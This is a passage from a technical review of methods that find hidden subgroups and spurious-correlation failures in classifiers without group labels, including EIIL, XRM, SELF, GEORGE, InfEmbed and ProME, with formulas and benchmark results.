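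LfF also relies on the shortcut being easier to learn than the real task. Nam and colleagues swapped the roles in the same dataset, training the network to predict colour with the digit as the spurious attribute. The correlation was as strong as before, but accuracy was 99.97%. Losses on majority-group and minority-group images were almost indistinguishable throughout training, so they could not be used to separate the groups. Someone using LfF therefore has to judge in advance whether the shortcut is easier to learn. The method outputs a set of example weights, so getting a list of suspected minority-group examples would require a cut-off.

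### EIIL: the split on which a model is least consistent

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from a definition of what a good classifier should do. Divide the data into *environments*, which are subsets collected under different conditions. A model's output $\Phi(x)$ is *invariant* if examples with the same output are equally likely to have a given label in every environment:

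$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h.$$

A developer who knows the environments can train a model to satisfy this condition. EIIL handles unknown environments by searching for the split of the data on which an existing model violates the condition most.

The Waterbirds background rule shows why such a split is informative. Of the 1,241 training images with a water background, 1,057 (85%) show waterbirds and 184 show landbirds. If the waterbirds go in one environment and the landbirds in the other, the same output, "waterbird", is always right in the first and never in the second. If the land-background images are also split so that those the rule gets right go in the first environment, the first holds the majority groups and the second holds the minority groups. Creager and colleagues prove that when a model uses only the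 spurious attribute, no split violates invariance more than this one.

For a real network, they measure the violation with a penalty from *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), an earlier method for known environments. The penalty multiplies the model's score by a number $w$ and measures how quickly the loss in each environment changes as $w$ moves away from 1. If $q_i$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to the first environment, the objective for a model with a single score is

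$$\max_{q}\; \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i\, g_i\right| + \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1 - q_i)\, g_i\right|, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\, \ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1}.$$

The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the standard way and freeze it.
2. Start from random values of $q_i$, adjust them by gradient steps to increase the objective, and then draw each example's environment at random with probability $q_i$.
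3. Train a new model from scratch with IRM or group DRO, using the two inferred environments.

With two classes, the best EIIL split puts all the reference model's errors in one environment and all its correct predictions in the other, as in JTT. Raising $w$ makes every prediction more confident, which lowers the loss on correctly classified examples ($g_i < 0$) and raises it on misclassified ones ($g_i > 0$). Separating them makes the two sums largest because positive and negative terms never cancel. Creager and colleagues got this split on CivilComments, where the gradient search was slow and they used a faster rule based on the model's confidence.

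EIIL differs from JTT mainly in how it uses the errors. JTT repeats them a fixed number of times, $\lambda$, which has to be tuned, while in EIIL group DRO sets the balance between the two environments during training. It still matters when the reference model stops training, since Creager and colleagues got better environments on Waterbirds from one that was not fully trained. EIIL's worst-group accuracy there was 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for standard training and 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. On CivilComments the figures were 67.0%, 61.6% and 69.8%, in the same order.

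EIIL did best on a two-colour version of Colored MNIST, in which colour matches the label in 85% of training images and 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only the shape of the digit can reach 75% accuracy. Standard training scored 13.8% on the test images and EIIL scored 68.4%, slightly more than IRM with the dataset's own environments (65.5%). Those environments differ only in how often colour matches the label (80% or 90% of the time). The ideal EIIL split gives a much stronger contrast, with colour matching the label 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other.

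EIIL did badly on the same dataset when Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels below 10%, though standard training did well. Shape had become a better predictor than colour, so the reference model learned shape. Its errors were presumably now mostly mislabelled digits, and making a model invariant across groups based on those errors discourages it from using shape. EIIL worked at every noise level when a hand-written rule that used only colour replaced the reference model.

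A 2025 comparison separates the quality of the split from what happens afterwards. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, introduce SCER, a training method that normally needs group labels, and also test it with environments from EIIL. SCER computes the average embedding of each combination of class and environment. Differences between environments within a class give a spurious direction, $\Delta_s$, and differences between classes within an environment give a core direction, $\Delta_c$. It then minimises

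$$L = L_{\text{worst}} + \lambda_s\, \mathrm{cor}(\beta, \Delta_s)\, \lVert \Delta_s \rVert - \lambda_c\, \mathrm{cor}(\beta, \Delta_c)\, \lVert \Delta_c \rVert,$$

where $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the worst group's loss, $\beta$ stands for the weights of the last layer, and $\mathrm{cor}$ measures how closely those weights line up with a direction.

On two-colour Colored MNIST, the environments EIIL inferred matched the true groups for over 95% of examples. Average test accuracy was 58.5% when Park and colleagues followed EIIL with IRM, 68.2% with group DRO and 72.6% with SCER. Because the labels were so accurate, most of this variation must come from the second stage. SCER's lead over group DRO is uncertain, because the scores varied by 5.5 and 7.0 points between runs. EIIL with IRM also scored ten points lower than Creager and colleagues reported on the same data design. The comparison gives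 no worst-group figures. It is good evidence that EIIL can recover a simple colour shortcut, but it doesn't show how well EIIL works on photographs or text.

### XRM: errors on examples a network has not seen

A fully trained network may classify a minority-group example correctly because it has learned the real task or because it has memorised that example, and you can't tell which from its training errors. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) introduces cross-risk minimization (XRM), which deals with this by judging each example with a network that did not train on it.

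XRM works as follows:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and give one half to each of two networks, the "twins".
2. At every update, train each twin on its own half and also compute its predictions for the other half.
3. Wherever a twin confidently predicts a different label for an example it is not training on, change that example's label to the prediction, with a probability that grows with the confidence.
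4. After training, put an example in the suspect environment if either twin's prediction differs from its original label. Combining this mark with the class gives the groups for group DRO.

If the twin gives its predicted class a probability of $p$ and there are $C$ classes, the probability of a change in step 3 is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C - 1}.$$

With two classes this equals $2p - 1$. An untrained network with $p = 0.5$ changes no labels, while a prediction made with 95% confidence replaces the label nine times in ten.

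Step 3 puts wrong labels into the training data to make the twins worse at the real task. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that an ordinary network gets more than half of the worst group right on new Waterbirds images, so using only its errors on unseen images would miss many of the group's members. Suppose the first twin is confident that an unseen landbird on water is a waterbird. XRM relabels the image as a waterbird, so the second twin, which trains on this image, has one fewer example that contradicts the background rule. The second twin then relies more on the background and makes the same kind of mistake on the first twin's half of the data. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber".

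On Waterbirds, nearly all the label changes were in the two minority groups. The number of changes levelled off during training, so training didn't have to stop within a narrow window. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins' settings from the run that ends with the most changed labels, which requires no group annotations. XRM stopped working well when they removed either the split into halves or the label changes. The twins can also classify validation images, so XRM assigns groups to those too.

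Group DRO did about as well with XRM's groups as with the human annotations. Worst-group accuracy was 88.1% with XRM's groups and 86.5% with human annotations on Waterbirds, 89.1% and 88.3% on CelebA, 72.1% and 73.4% on MultiNLI, and 72.2% and 73.8% on CivilComments.

But the groups XRM finds may not match the ones people would label. In one experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues pooled the art, cartoons and sketches from PACS, a collection of pictures in different styles. XRM put 97% of the houses in the art images into one environment and every sketched house into the other, but it put all the dogs in a single environment, whatever the style. XRM always makes two environments per class, so it could not have separated all three styles.

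Like LfF, XRM treats whatever a network learns fastest as the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues built two datasets whose training images are statistically identical, so a user could not tell from those images which dataset they had. In both, colour matches the label in 85% of training images and shape in 75%. In the first dataset, shape still predicts the label at test time but colour does not, and XRM with group DRO scored 71% while standard training scored 37%. In the second, colour is the reliable feature, and XRM with group DRO scored 57% while standard training scored 85%.

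Holding examples out also does not help with wrong labels. Pezeshki and colleagues note that CrossSplit, an earlier method for noisy data, treats a confident error on an unseen example as a sign that its label is wrong. XRM treats such an error as a sign that the example belongs to a minority group, so on data with many wrong labels its suspect environment is likely to contain both mislabelled and minority examples.

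### SELF: disagreement between an early and a late model

The methods above all compare a model's output with the label. LaBonte and colleagues compare two models with each other, in a method they call *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF). They train a network in the standard way and keep a copy from partway through, after 10%, 20% or 50% of training. They run both versions on data held out from training and select the $n$ examples on which the two differ most:

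$$D = \underset{S \subseteq X,\; |S| = n}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, g(x)\big).$$

Here $X$ is the held-out data, $f$ and $g$ are the late and early models, and KL divergence measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are. The divergence is 0.75 if the probability of "waterbird" has risen from 0.1 to 0.6, but only 0.02 if it has risen from 0.95 to 0.99. Somebody then labels the selected examples with their class, and LaBonte and colleagues adjust only the network's last layer on them, drawing equally from each class. They tried values of $n$ from 20 to 500, so the method needs class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data on the larger datasets.

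A short calculation shows why two models should disagree most on minority groups. Suppose the early and late models have the same features and differ only in how they divide a fixed total weight between the core feature and the spurious one. Let $c$ and $d$ be the strengths of these features in an example, and let $\delta$ be the weight that moves from one to the other between the early model and the late one. In a majority-group example, both features favour the correct label, so the loss from one partly offsets the gain from the other and the score changes by $|\delta|\,|c - d|$. In a minority-group example, the features oppose each other, so the two changes add up to $|\delta|(c + d)$. The minority-group change is larger by $2|\delta|\min(c, d)$, whether the late model relies on the spurious feature more or less than the early one.

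That last property matters on CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues found that an ordinary network's worst-group validation accuracy fell as training went on. JTT assumes that the early network does badly on the worst group and that the later one improves. LfF also depends on the network learning the shortcut first. On CivilComments the early model did better on the worst group than the later one, so its errors are a poor guide to the groups that the finished model will fail on.

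LaBonte and colleagues selected sets of examples in different ways, and the next table gives the share of each set that comes from the worst groups. The worst groups are both minority groups in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA, toxic comments that mention an identity in CivilComments, and entailed or neutral pairs with a negation in MultiNLI.

| How the examples were selected | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
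|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out data | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Highest loss, late model | 45% | 25% | 51% | 4% |
| Highest loss, early model | 45% | 7% | 37% | 20% |
| Disagreement, late and early models | 67% | 2% | 24% | 4% |

Disagreement is a fairly weak way to find the worst group. It beats misclassification only on Waterbirds, where half of the held-out images already belong to the minority groups. On CelebA, 2% of the images it selected showed blond men, which is at most about ten in a set of 500.

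The 51% for misclassification on CivilComments is slightly lower than picking toxic comments at random would have achieved, since about 58% of the toxic comments in the validation set mention an identity. Like the JTT error set on this dataset, the selection may have identified little more than the rarer class.

Selecting more of the worst group did not guarantee a better classifier either. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 62.7% after finetuning on the late model's misclassified comments and 79.1% after finetuning on the disagreements, even though the worst group made up half as large a share of the disagreements. The misclassified comments seem to have been too hard, since the model got only 0.4% of them right after its last layer was adjusted, compared with 58% of the disagreements. Finetuning on randomly chosen comments gave 80.5%, so on this dataset there is no sign that using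 disagreements did more than avoid the damage caused by using misclassified comments. Balancing the classes probably accounts for most of the gain.

### How the four compare

LfF and EIIL predate JTT's published results and generally score lower than JTT. Pezeshki and colleagues collected worst-group accuracies from earlier papers, all for methods tuned with group-labelled validation data. On Waterbirds, LfF scored 78.0%, EIIL 78.7% and JTT 86.7%. On CelebA, they scored 77.2%, 77.8% and 81.1%. XRM's scores are higher than all of these. SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, but it finetunes on validation images, which in Waterbirds are much better balanced than the training set.

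| Method | Signal | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| LfF | High loss in a network trained to favour easy examples, relative to a second network | The shortcut is no easier to learn than the real task |
| EIIL | The split on which a reference model is least consistent, ideally its errors against the rest | The reference model does not rely on the shortcut |
| XRM | Errors by networks that did not train on the example and that reinforce each other's bias | The feature learned fastest is the right one |
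| SELF | Change in a model's predictions between an early and a late stage of training | Both stages rely on the shortcut equally |

Wrong labels are a danger for LfF, EIIL and XRM, as they are for JTT. SELF selects held-out examples without looking at their labels, so a wrong label doesn't make an example more likely to be selected. But SELF detects only that the model's prediction changed, which can happen for many reasons besides a shortcut.

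## Can clusters in a classifier's own features reveal the group?

Examples that share a background or a marking often have similar embeddings, so a classifier's features might show whether it gets examples wrong for one reason or several. A list of the misclassified examples doesn't show this. GEORGE, a method that Sohoni and colleagues first presented in 2020, clusters the embeddings into sets of nearby points to find hidden groups. It uses no group annotations, even for validation.

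### The procedure

1. Train a network on the class labels in the standard way.
2. Take its penultimate-layer features for every training example.
3. Reduce those features to one or two numbers per example.
4. Within each class, cluster the reduced features. Try every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keep the one with the highest silhouette score.
5. Split each cluster into five pieces, and make a piece a cluster of its own if it is better separated than before.
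6. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Of the versions saved during training, keep the one that does best on its worst cluster in the validation set.

Step 3 usually uses UMAP, which places the examples on a plane so that near neighbours in the original features stay near each other. The networks for photographs have 2,048 penultimate-layer features, and Sohoni and colleagues found that clustering was faster and usually better after UMAP. Their alternative is the *loss component*, a single number giving an example's distance from the classifier's decision boundary and which side it is on.

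The silhouette score in step 4 measures how well an example fits its cluster:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the example's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the cluster is compact and far from the others. A score near 0 means the example lies on the border between two clusters.

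Step 5 is there because standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. One of these methods, *k-means*, places $k$ centres so as to minimise the total squared distance from each example to its nearest centre. Sohoni and colleagues noticed the problem by looking at plots and don't explain it, but the k-means objective suggests a reason. Suppose 1,000 examples lie along a line in a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 1, and another 10 sit together six standard deviations from the middle. With two centres, separating the ten leaves a total squared distance of about 1,000. Splitting the large cluster in half and adding the ten to the nearer half lowers the total to about 630, so this solution scores better even though it hides the small cluster.

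Using more clusters helps up to a point. Sohoni and colleagues tested this on U-MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and 95% of the eights are missing from the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 95.0% with 2 clusters per class, 96.3% with 5, 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100. Step 5 therefore keeps a piece of a split cluster only if its points have a higher silhouette score than before the split and it has more than a minimum number of members.

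On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE skipped UMAP because the loss component had a better silhouette score, and skipped step 5 because splitting a one-dimensional cluster gave odd results. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering on the loss component amounts to picking the examples that the first network got wrong or nearly wrong. GEORGE is therefore close to JTT on these two benchmarks. It used the full procedure only on U-MNIST and a set of skin-lesion images.

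### Why a failing group should be partly separable

A network's last layer takes only the features as input, so if two groups in a class had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the groups' feature distributions differ, which is a reason to look for the groups in feature space.

Sohoni and colleagues make this quantitative for two groups of equal size, with accuracies $x$ and $y$, where $x > y$. If we simply split the class into correct and incorrect predictions, the first group's share of the correct ones and the second group's share of the incorrect ones are

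$$\frac{x}{x + y} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 - y}{2 - x - y}.$$

Both are more than one half. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, the shares are 60% and 80%.

Hidden groups are usually much smaller than this. If the group with 60% accuracy makes up 5% of its class, as waterbirds on land do, it accounts for only 17% of the errors ($0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.020$ of the class, against $0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.095$ from the other group). That is more than three times its share of the class, but 17% precision is too low for the set of errors to count as a discovered group.

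The argument also holds only if the accuracy gap exists on the data being clustered, so the network can't be one that fits every training image. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues heavily regularized the first network and found that this spread the examples further apart along the loss component.

More importantly, the argument guarantees only as much separation between the groups as the errors already show. Two groups can differ on average and still form one continuous cloud, with no gap for a clustering method to find. Only experiments can show whether the features contain more information about the groups than the errors do.

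### What the theorem guarantees

Sohoni and colleagues give an example in which knowing the groups during training greatly improves accuracy on the rare ones. Each input has two features. In the first class, the common group lies around $(4, 4)$ and the rare group around $(-4, 2)$. In the second class, the common group lies around $(-4, -4)$ and the rare group around $(4, -2)$. As the rare groups become rarer and every group becomes more compact, standard training approaches a rule that adds the two features and predicts the first class if the sum is positive. The sum is about $-2$ for the rare group in the first class, so the rule misclassifies nearly all of it. Group DRO learns weights in the ratio $-1$ to $4$. With weights of $-1$ and $4$, both groups in the first class score about $12$ and both in the second score about $-12$, so nearly everything is classified correctly.

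The theorem concerns how much data GEORGE needs to reach the best possible worst-group loss. It relies on a way to estimate a group's loss without knowing which examples belong to the group. Each example $x$ in class $y$ gets the weight

$$w(x, c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid y)},$$

which is large where members of group $c$ are common relative to the class as a whole. The weighted average of the losses over the class is then an unbiased estimate of the group's average loss. The true distributions are unknown, so the method fits them to the data as a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread). If every group really is a distinct Gaussian, the resulting classifier $\hat f$ satisfies, with high probability,

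$$R_{\text{worst}}(\hat f) - \min_f R_{\text{worst}}(f) \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $R_{\text{worst}}$ is the worst group's loss, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Group DRO with the true labels has the same rate, in which halving the excess loss takes about four times as much data.

The most important assumption is that the groups are Gaussian in a feature space the developer has access to. A trained network's features are only a substitute for that space, and they depend on the network. On U-MNIST, the digits formed clear clusters in the features of a small convolutional network but were much less separate in those of a fully connected one. The fitting algorithm also needs the true number of groups, whereas GEORGE has to estimate it. The theorem lets an example belong partly to several groups, with a weight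 for each, but the experiments assign each example to a single cluster, which worked better in early tests.

Even if the rate matches group DRO's, a rare group could need far more data because of the rate's hidden constants. In the proof, the error of the fitted distributions enters the loss estimate multiplied by as much as $3M/\pi_{\min}$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest group's estimated share of the data. For a group with a 1.2% share, like waterbirds on land, that factor is about $250M$.

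### How well the clusters match the groups

Sohoni and colleagues checked the clusters by comparing each poorly performing group with the cluster that matched it best. They repeated this with several first networks. The table gives precision and recall levels and the share of trials in which a cluster exceeded both. "BiT" marks a version that clusters the features of a pretrained network instead.

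| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Blond men, BiT features | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Eights (U-MNIST) | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Benign lesions without a patch | about half | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
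| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |

The fraction of a class that falls in a cluster is the group's share of that class times the cluster's recall, divided by its precision. For blond men this gives $6\% \times 0.88 / 0.14$, or about 38% of all blond images. A developer who looked through this cluster would see roughly six women for every man and might not notice what was unusual about it. The BiT cluster contains about 4% of the blond images, nearly all of them men, but it misses almost a third of the blond men. These sizes are approximate because the published figures are thresholds, not averages.

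On Waterbirds, GEORGE's clusters isolate the failing group no better than a list of the classifier's errors. GEORGE clusters each class separately, so its cluster should be compared with only the waterbirds in the JTT error set. About 26% of those are on land, compared with 19% in GEORGE's cluster, and recall is about the same (88% and 91%). One would expect this from clustering on the loss component.

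The full procedure did better on U-MNIST. Eights make up 1.2% of their class but 54% of one cluster, an enrichment of about 45 within the class. Eights are probably easier to find by clustering than waterbirds on land because they have a distinctive shape of their own.

### From clusters to worst-group accuracy

The next table shows group DRO's results with these clusters. The skin-lesion results are AUC values for distinguishing the given benign group from malignant lesions. The 90.7% for group DRO on Waterbirds is the figure Garg and colleagues quote.

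| Worst-group result | Standard training | GEORGE | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| CelebA, BiT features | – | 87.3% | – |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Skin lesions, no patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| Skin lesions, biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

GEORGE closed about half the gap on Waterbirds and about a quarter on CelebA. The CelebA gain is weak evidence that the clusters helped, because two cruder methods did better there. One was group DRO with the two classes as its groups, and the other used random groups of the same sizes as the true ones.

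Part of the shortfall on Waterbirds came from choosing which saved version of the network to keep. Sohoni and colleagues normally weight the validation images to match the training proportions. When they skipped this weighting and used the better-balanced validation set as it was, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%. With the true validation groups, it was 83.8%.

The clusters can also provide a proxy for worst-group accuracy, namely the accuracy on the worst cluster.

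| Model | Worst true group | Worst cluster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 63.3% | 76.8% | 97.3% |
| Waterbirds, GEORGE | 76.2% | 78.3% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, standard training | 40.3% | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, GEORGE | 53.7% | 70.8% | 94.6% |
| U-MNIST, standard training | 93.9% | 92.3% | 98.2% |

In each case, worst-cluster accuracy is much closer than average accuracy to the true worst-group accuracy. It is too high on Waterbirds and CelebA because majority-group examples mixed into the clusters raise their accuracy. It is slightly too low on U-MNIST because GEORGE often found a small cluster of sevens written with a crossbar, on which accuracy was below 90%.

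The worst cluster can score low without being a hidden group. Clustering on the loss component gathers examples near or beyond the decision boundary, and such a cluster would probably have low accuracy even if its members had nothing else in common.

### Pretrained or task-trained features?

BiT is an image network pretrained on a very large collection of photographs. Sohoni and colleagues ran k-means directly on its 2,048 features, without first training a network on the task. On CelebA, this raised GEORGE's worst-group accuracy from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to what group DRO achieves with the true groups. Among people who are not blond, the clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy. The clusters also gave a better estimate of the standard CelebA model's worst-group accuracy, 33.9% against a true figure of 40.3%.

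On the other three datasets, BiT's features did worse than those from a network trained on the task. Their clusters had lower precision and recall for the poorly performing groups, and on the digits the eights never got a cluster of their own. Plausibly, general-purpose features work when the hidden property matters in ordinary photographs, as gender does in portraits, and fail when it is specific to the task.

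The developer would still have to know which features to use. BiT clusters had lower silhouette scores on every dataset, including CelebA, so GEORGE's automatic selection, which uses that score, would have rejected the features that worked best. Sohoni and colleagues suggest choosing the features with a small validation set that has group labels. The 87.3% therefore shows that the BiT features contained useful information about the groups, but GEORGE would not have selected those features without help.

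### A subgroup that nobody had labelled

The best evidence that clustering can discover something new comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) images of skin lesions. The task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Many of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them very easy to classify. The researchers knew about the patches and had treated "patch" and "no patch" as the groups.

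In 70% of trials, GEORGE split the benign images without a patch into further clusters. The researchers checked the image records and found that in one cluster, at least 77% of the images came from lesions that had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The standard model had an AUC of 0.957 overall, 0.922 for benign lesions without a patch, and 0.875 for those that had needed a biopsy, which doctors had also found hard to diagnose.

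Finding the subgroup did not improve the classifier. GEORGE left the AUC for biopsy cases almost unchanged, and so did group DRO with the true patch labels. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently hard to classify, which group labels can't fix. Knowing the subgroup still helps in deciding when to trust the model, but someone had to interpret the cluster, which required a record of how each diagnosis was made.

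### Clustering by influence

GEORGE groups images that the network represents similarly, whether or not they fail for the same reason. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups examples by the reason they fail instead. Its method, InfEmbed, clusters test examples whose predictions depend on the same training examples.

It uses *influence functions*, which estimate how much the loss on a test example $z$ would change if the developer removed a training example $z'$ and retrained the model:

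$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which an example pushes the model's parameters, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Two test examples are alike if every training example has a similar influence on both. A full list of influences is as long as the training set, so InfEmbed compresses it into an embedding of about 100 numbers. The dot product of two such embeddings approximates the influence of one example on the other. InfEmbed then runs K-means on these embeddings to produce the slices.

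For a model's last layer, the similarity between two examples is approximately

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p') \;\times\; x^{\top}x',$$

where $y$ is the correct label written as a list of zeros and a one, $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $x$ is the example's features. The second factor compares features, as GEORGE does, and the first compares mistakes. If a network gives two waterbirds a 10% probability of being waterbirds, the first factor is 1.62. If it gives one of them 95%, the factor drops to 0.09. Confident correct predictions therefore have little effect, while mistakes group together by type and by appearance.

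InfEmbed can also identify the training examples that most hurt the classifier's performance on a slice. In one test, Wang and colleagues used X-rays for estimating bone age. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty class and left the test images unmarked. The worst slice consisted of mid-puberty images, and about 80% of its most harmful training examples carried the artificial mark. In a photograph classifier, InfEmbed found a slice that mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The most harmful training images for that slice all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake.

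Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino, which clusters image-text embeddings, on dcbench, a benchmark of 1,235 models with deliberately introduced flaws. They scored each method by the share of the top ten examples in a discovered slice that belonged to the true slice. When the flaw was a spurious correlation, InfEmbed scored 0.55 against Domino's 0.45 on natural images, 0.62 against 0.60 on medical images and 0.65 against 0.55 on medical time series. Domino did better only on time series with wrong labels. Ten correct examples are enough for a person to recognise a problem, but the measure doesn't show how much of the group a slice contains.

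On SpotCheck, a benchmark of synthetic images, InfEmbed found 91% of the true failing groups, compared with 85% for the next best method, PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was higher, at 0.15 against 0.07. Neither comparison included GEORGE, so it remains unclear how much the influence information adds to ordinary features.

A coherent slice can also result from a labelling problem. In a set of news articles, InfEmbed found a group of 139, 97% of which the model misclassified, mostly by predicting "business" when the label was "science and technology". Many were about technology companies, and Wang and colleagues think the labels may be wrong. InfEmbed grouped the articles correctly, but a person had to read them to find this possible explanation.

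### Building the groups into the classifier

GEORGE discards its clusters after training, so users can't use the finished classifier to identify which group a new image belongs to. Garg and colleagues address this in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* with a *neural classification tree*. The tree divides each class by whether the network got the examples right, rather than by clustering their features.

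After a first training round of one to three epochs, each class is split into an "easy" node for the correctly classified examples and a "hard" node for the misclassified ones. On Waterbirds this gives four nodes: easy landbird, hard landbird, easy waterbird and hard waterbird. A second round trains the network to predict the node instead of just the class, and a third can split each node again. The node with the highest score gives both the predicted class and the suspected group.

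After the second round, the hard landbird node captured 82% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird node captured 74% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, 73% of blond men went to the hard blond node. These figures measure recall. Garg and colleagues don't report precision, but their other figures give a rough lower limit for it. The easy landbird node kept 92.3% of landbirds on land, so at most 7.7% went to the hard one. With groups in the same proportions as the training data, landbirds on water would be at least 36% of the landbirds in the hard node. The same calculation gives at least 27% for waterbirds on land and 15% for blond men. The nodes are probably somewhat purer than GEORGE's clusters on Waterbirds and may be about as pure on CelebA, but they are still far from pure on both.

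The table compares worst-group accuracies. Colored MNIST here has five classes of digits, each with its own colour in 99.5% of training images.

| Dataset | GEORGE | Neural classification tree |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.2% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | 53.7% | 86.1% |
| U-MNIST | 95.7% | 93.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 76.4% | 72.9% |

The tree is far ahead on the two photograph datasets and slightly behind on the digits. Garg and colleagues copied the GEORGE scores from earlier papers and left out the BiT version, whose 87.3% on CelebA is a little higher than the tree's score. They also list 92.5% on Waterbirds for ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that drove each prediction. Clustering can evidently compete with error-based splitting if its input is good.

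Garg and colleagues argue that separate classifiers for easy and hard examples can beat any single one. In their model with two Gaussian features, a single linear classifier has a worst-group error of at least 15.9%, while two specialists each have an error of 1.3%. The comparison assumes that each image reaches the right specialist. A real tree has to choose the specialist from the image, and in this model the spurious feature carries no information about the class when all four groups are equally common. No classifier that uses only the image can then have a worst-group error below 15.9%. The tree's results must therefore have another cause, such as the way it rebalances the training data.

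### Splitting at the median margin

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, use the features in yet another way. They average the embeddings in each class to get a *prototype*, and give every example a margin, which is its similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to the other. With embeddings and prototypes scaled to length 1, the margin is

$$s(x; y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y}),$$

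where $\phi(x)$ is the embedding and $\mu_y$ the prototype of class $y$. Examples with margins at or below the median form one environment, and the rest form the other. The network then continues training with penalties for behaving differently in the two environments. The margin is also the classifier's own score for the correct label, up to a constant factor, so this is again a ranking by how wrong the network is.

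A median split can't isolate a small group. The low-margin half of the Waterbirds training set has about 2,400 images, so even if it contained all 240 minority-group images, they would make up only 10% of it, twice their share of the full training set. The paper reports that minority-group images make up 68% of the low-margin environment and 1% of the other, but those figures appear to describe test images, half of which belong to the minority groups.

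ProME finishes by refitting the last layer on validation data with group labels. Its worst-group accuracy is 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The average, 87.0%, is 3.1 points higher than that of the best earlier method in the paper that uses validation groups the same way, but the earlier scores come from papers with different training settings.

The refitting seems to matter much more than the split. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage on Waterbirds, including one that split by loss instead of margin and one with no penalty for differences between environments. Their worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards, when the version that split by loss scored highest. When they instead refitted the last layer on group-balanced training data, which contains only 56 waterbirds on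 land, ProME's Waterbirds score fell from 92.5% to 73.8%.

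## Can image-text embeddings find failing slices and name them?

A cluster of embeddings has no description. When GEORGE isolated the benign skin lesions that had needed a biopsy, Sohoni and colleagues had to search the image records to find what they had in common. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text, offers a possible way to automate this step. Its *cross-modal embeddings* put images and text in one space, where a picture lies close to a phrase that fits it. If a set of failing images lies near the phrase "a photo of a forest", that phrase is a candidate name for the set.

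### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the task of *slice discovery* in *Domino*. A method receives a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples, preferably held out from training. It must return slices on which the classifier does clearly worse than on other data, and the examples in each slice must share a concept that an expert in the field would recognise.

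Each returned slice takes the form of a function $\psi^{(v)}$ that marks examples as in or out. The method succeeds if, for every true slice $S^{(u)}$, at least one of these functions has precision above some threshold $\beta$:

$$P\big(S^{(u)} = 1 \;\big|\; \psi^{(v)}(x, y) = 1\big) > \beta.$$

Recall doesn't count, so a method can succeed with slices that are far too incomplete to serve as group labels for group DRO.

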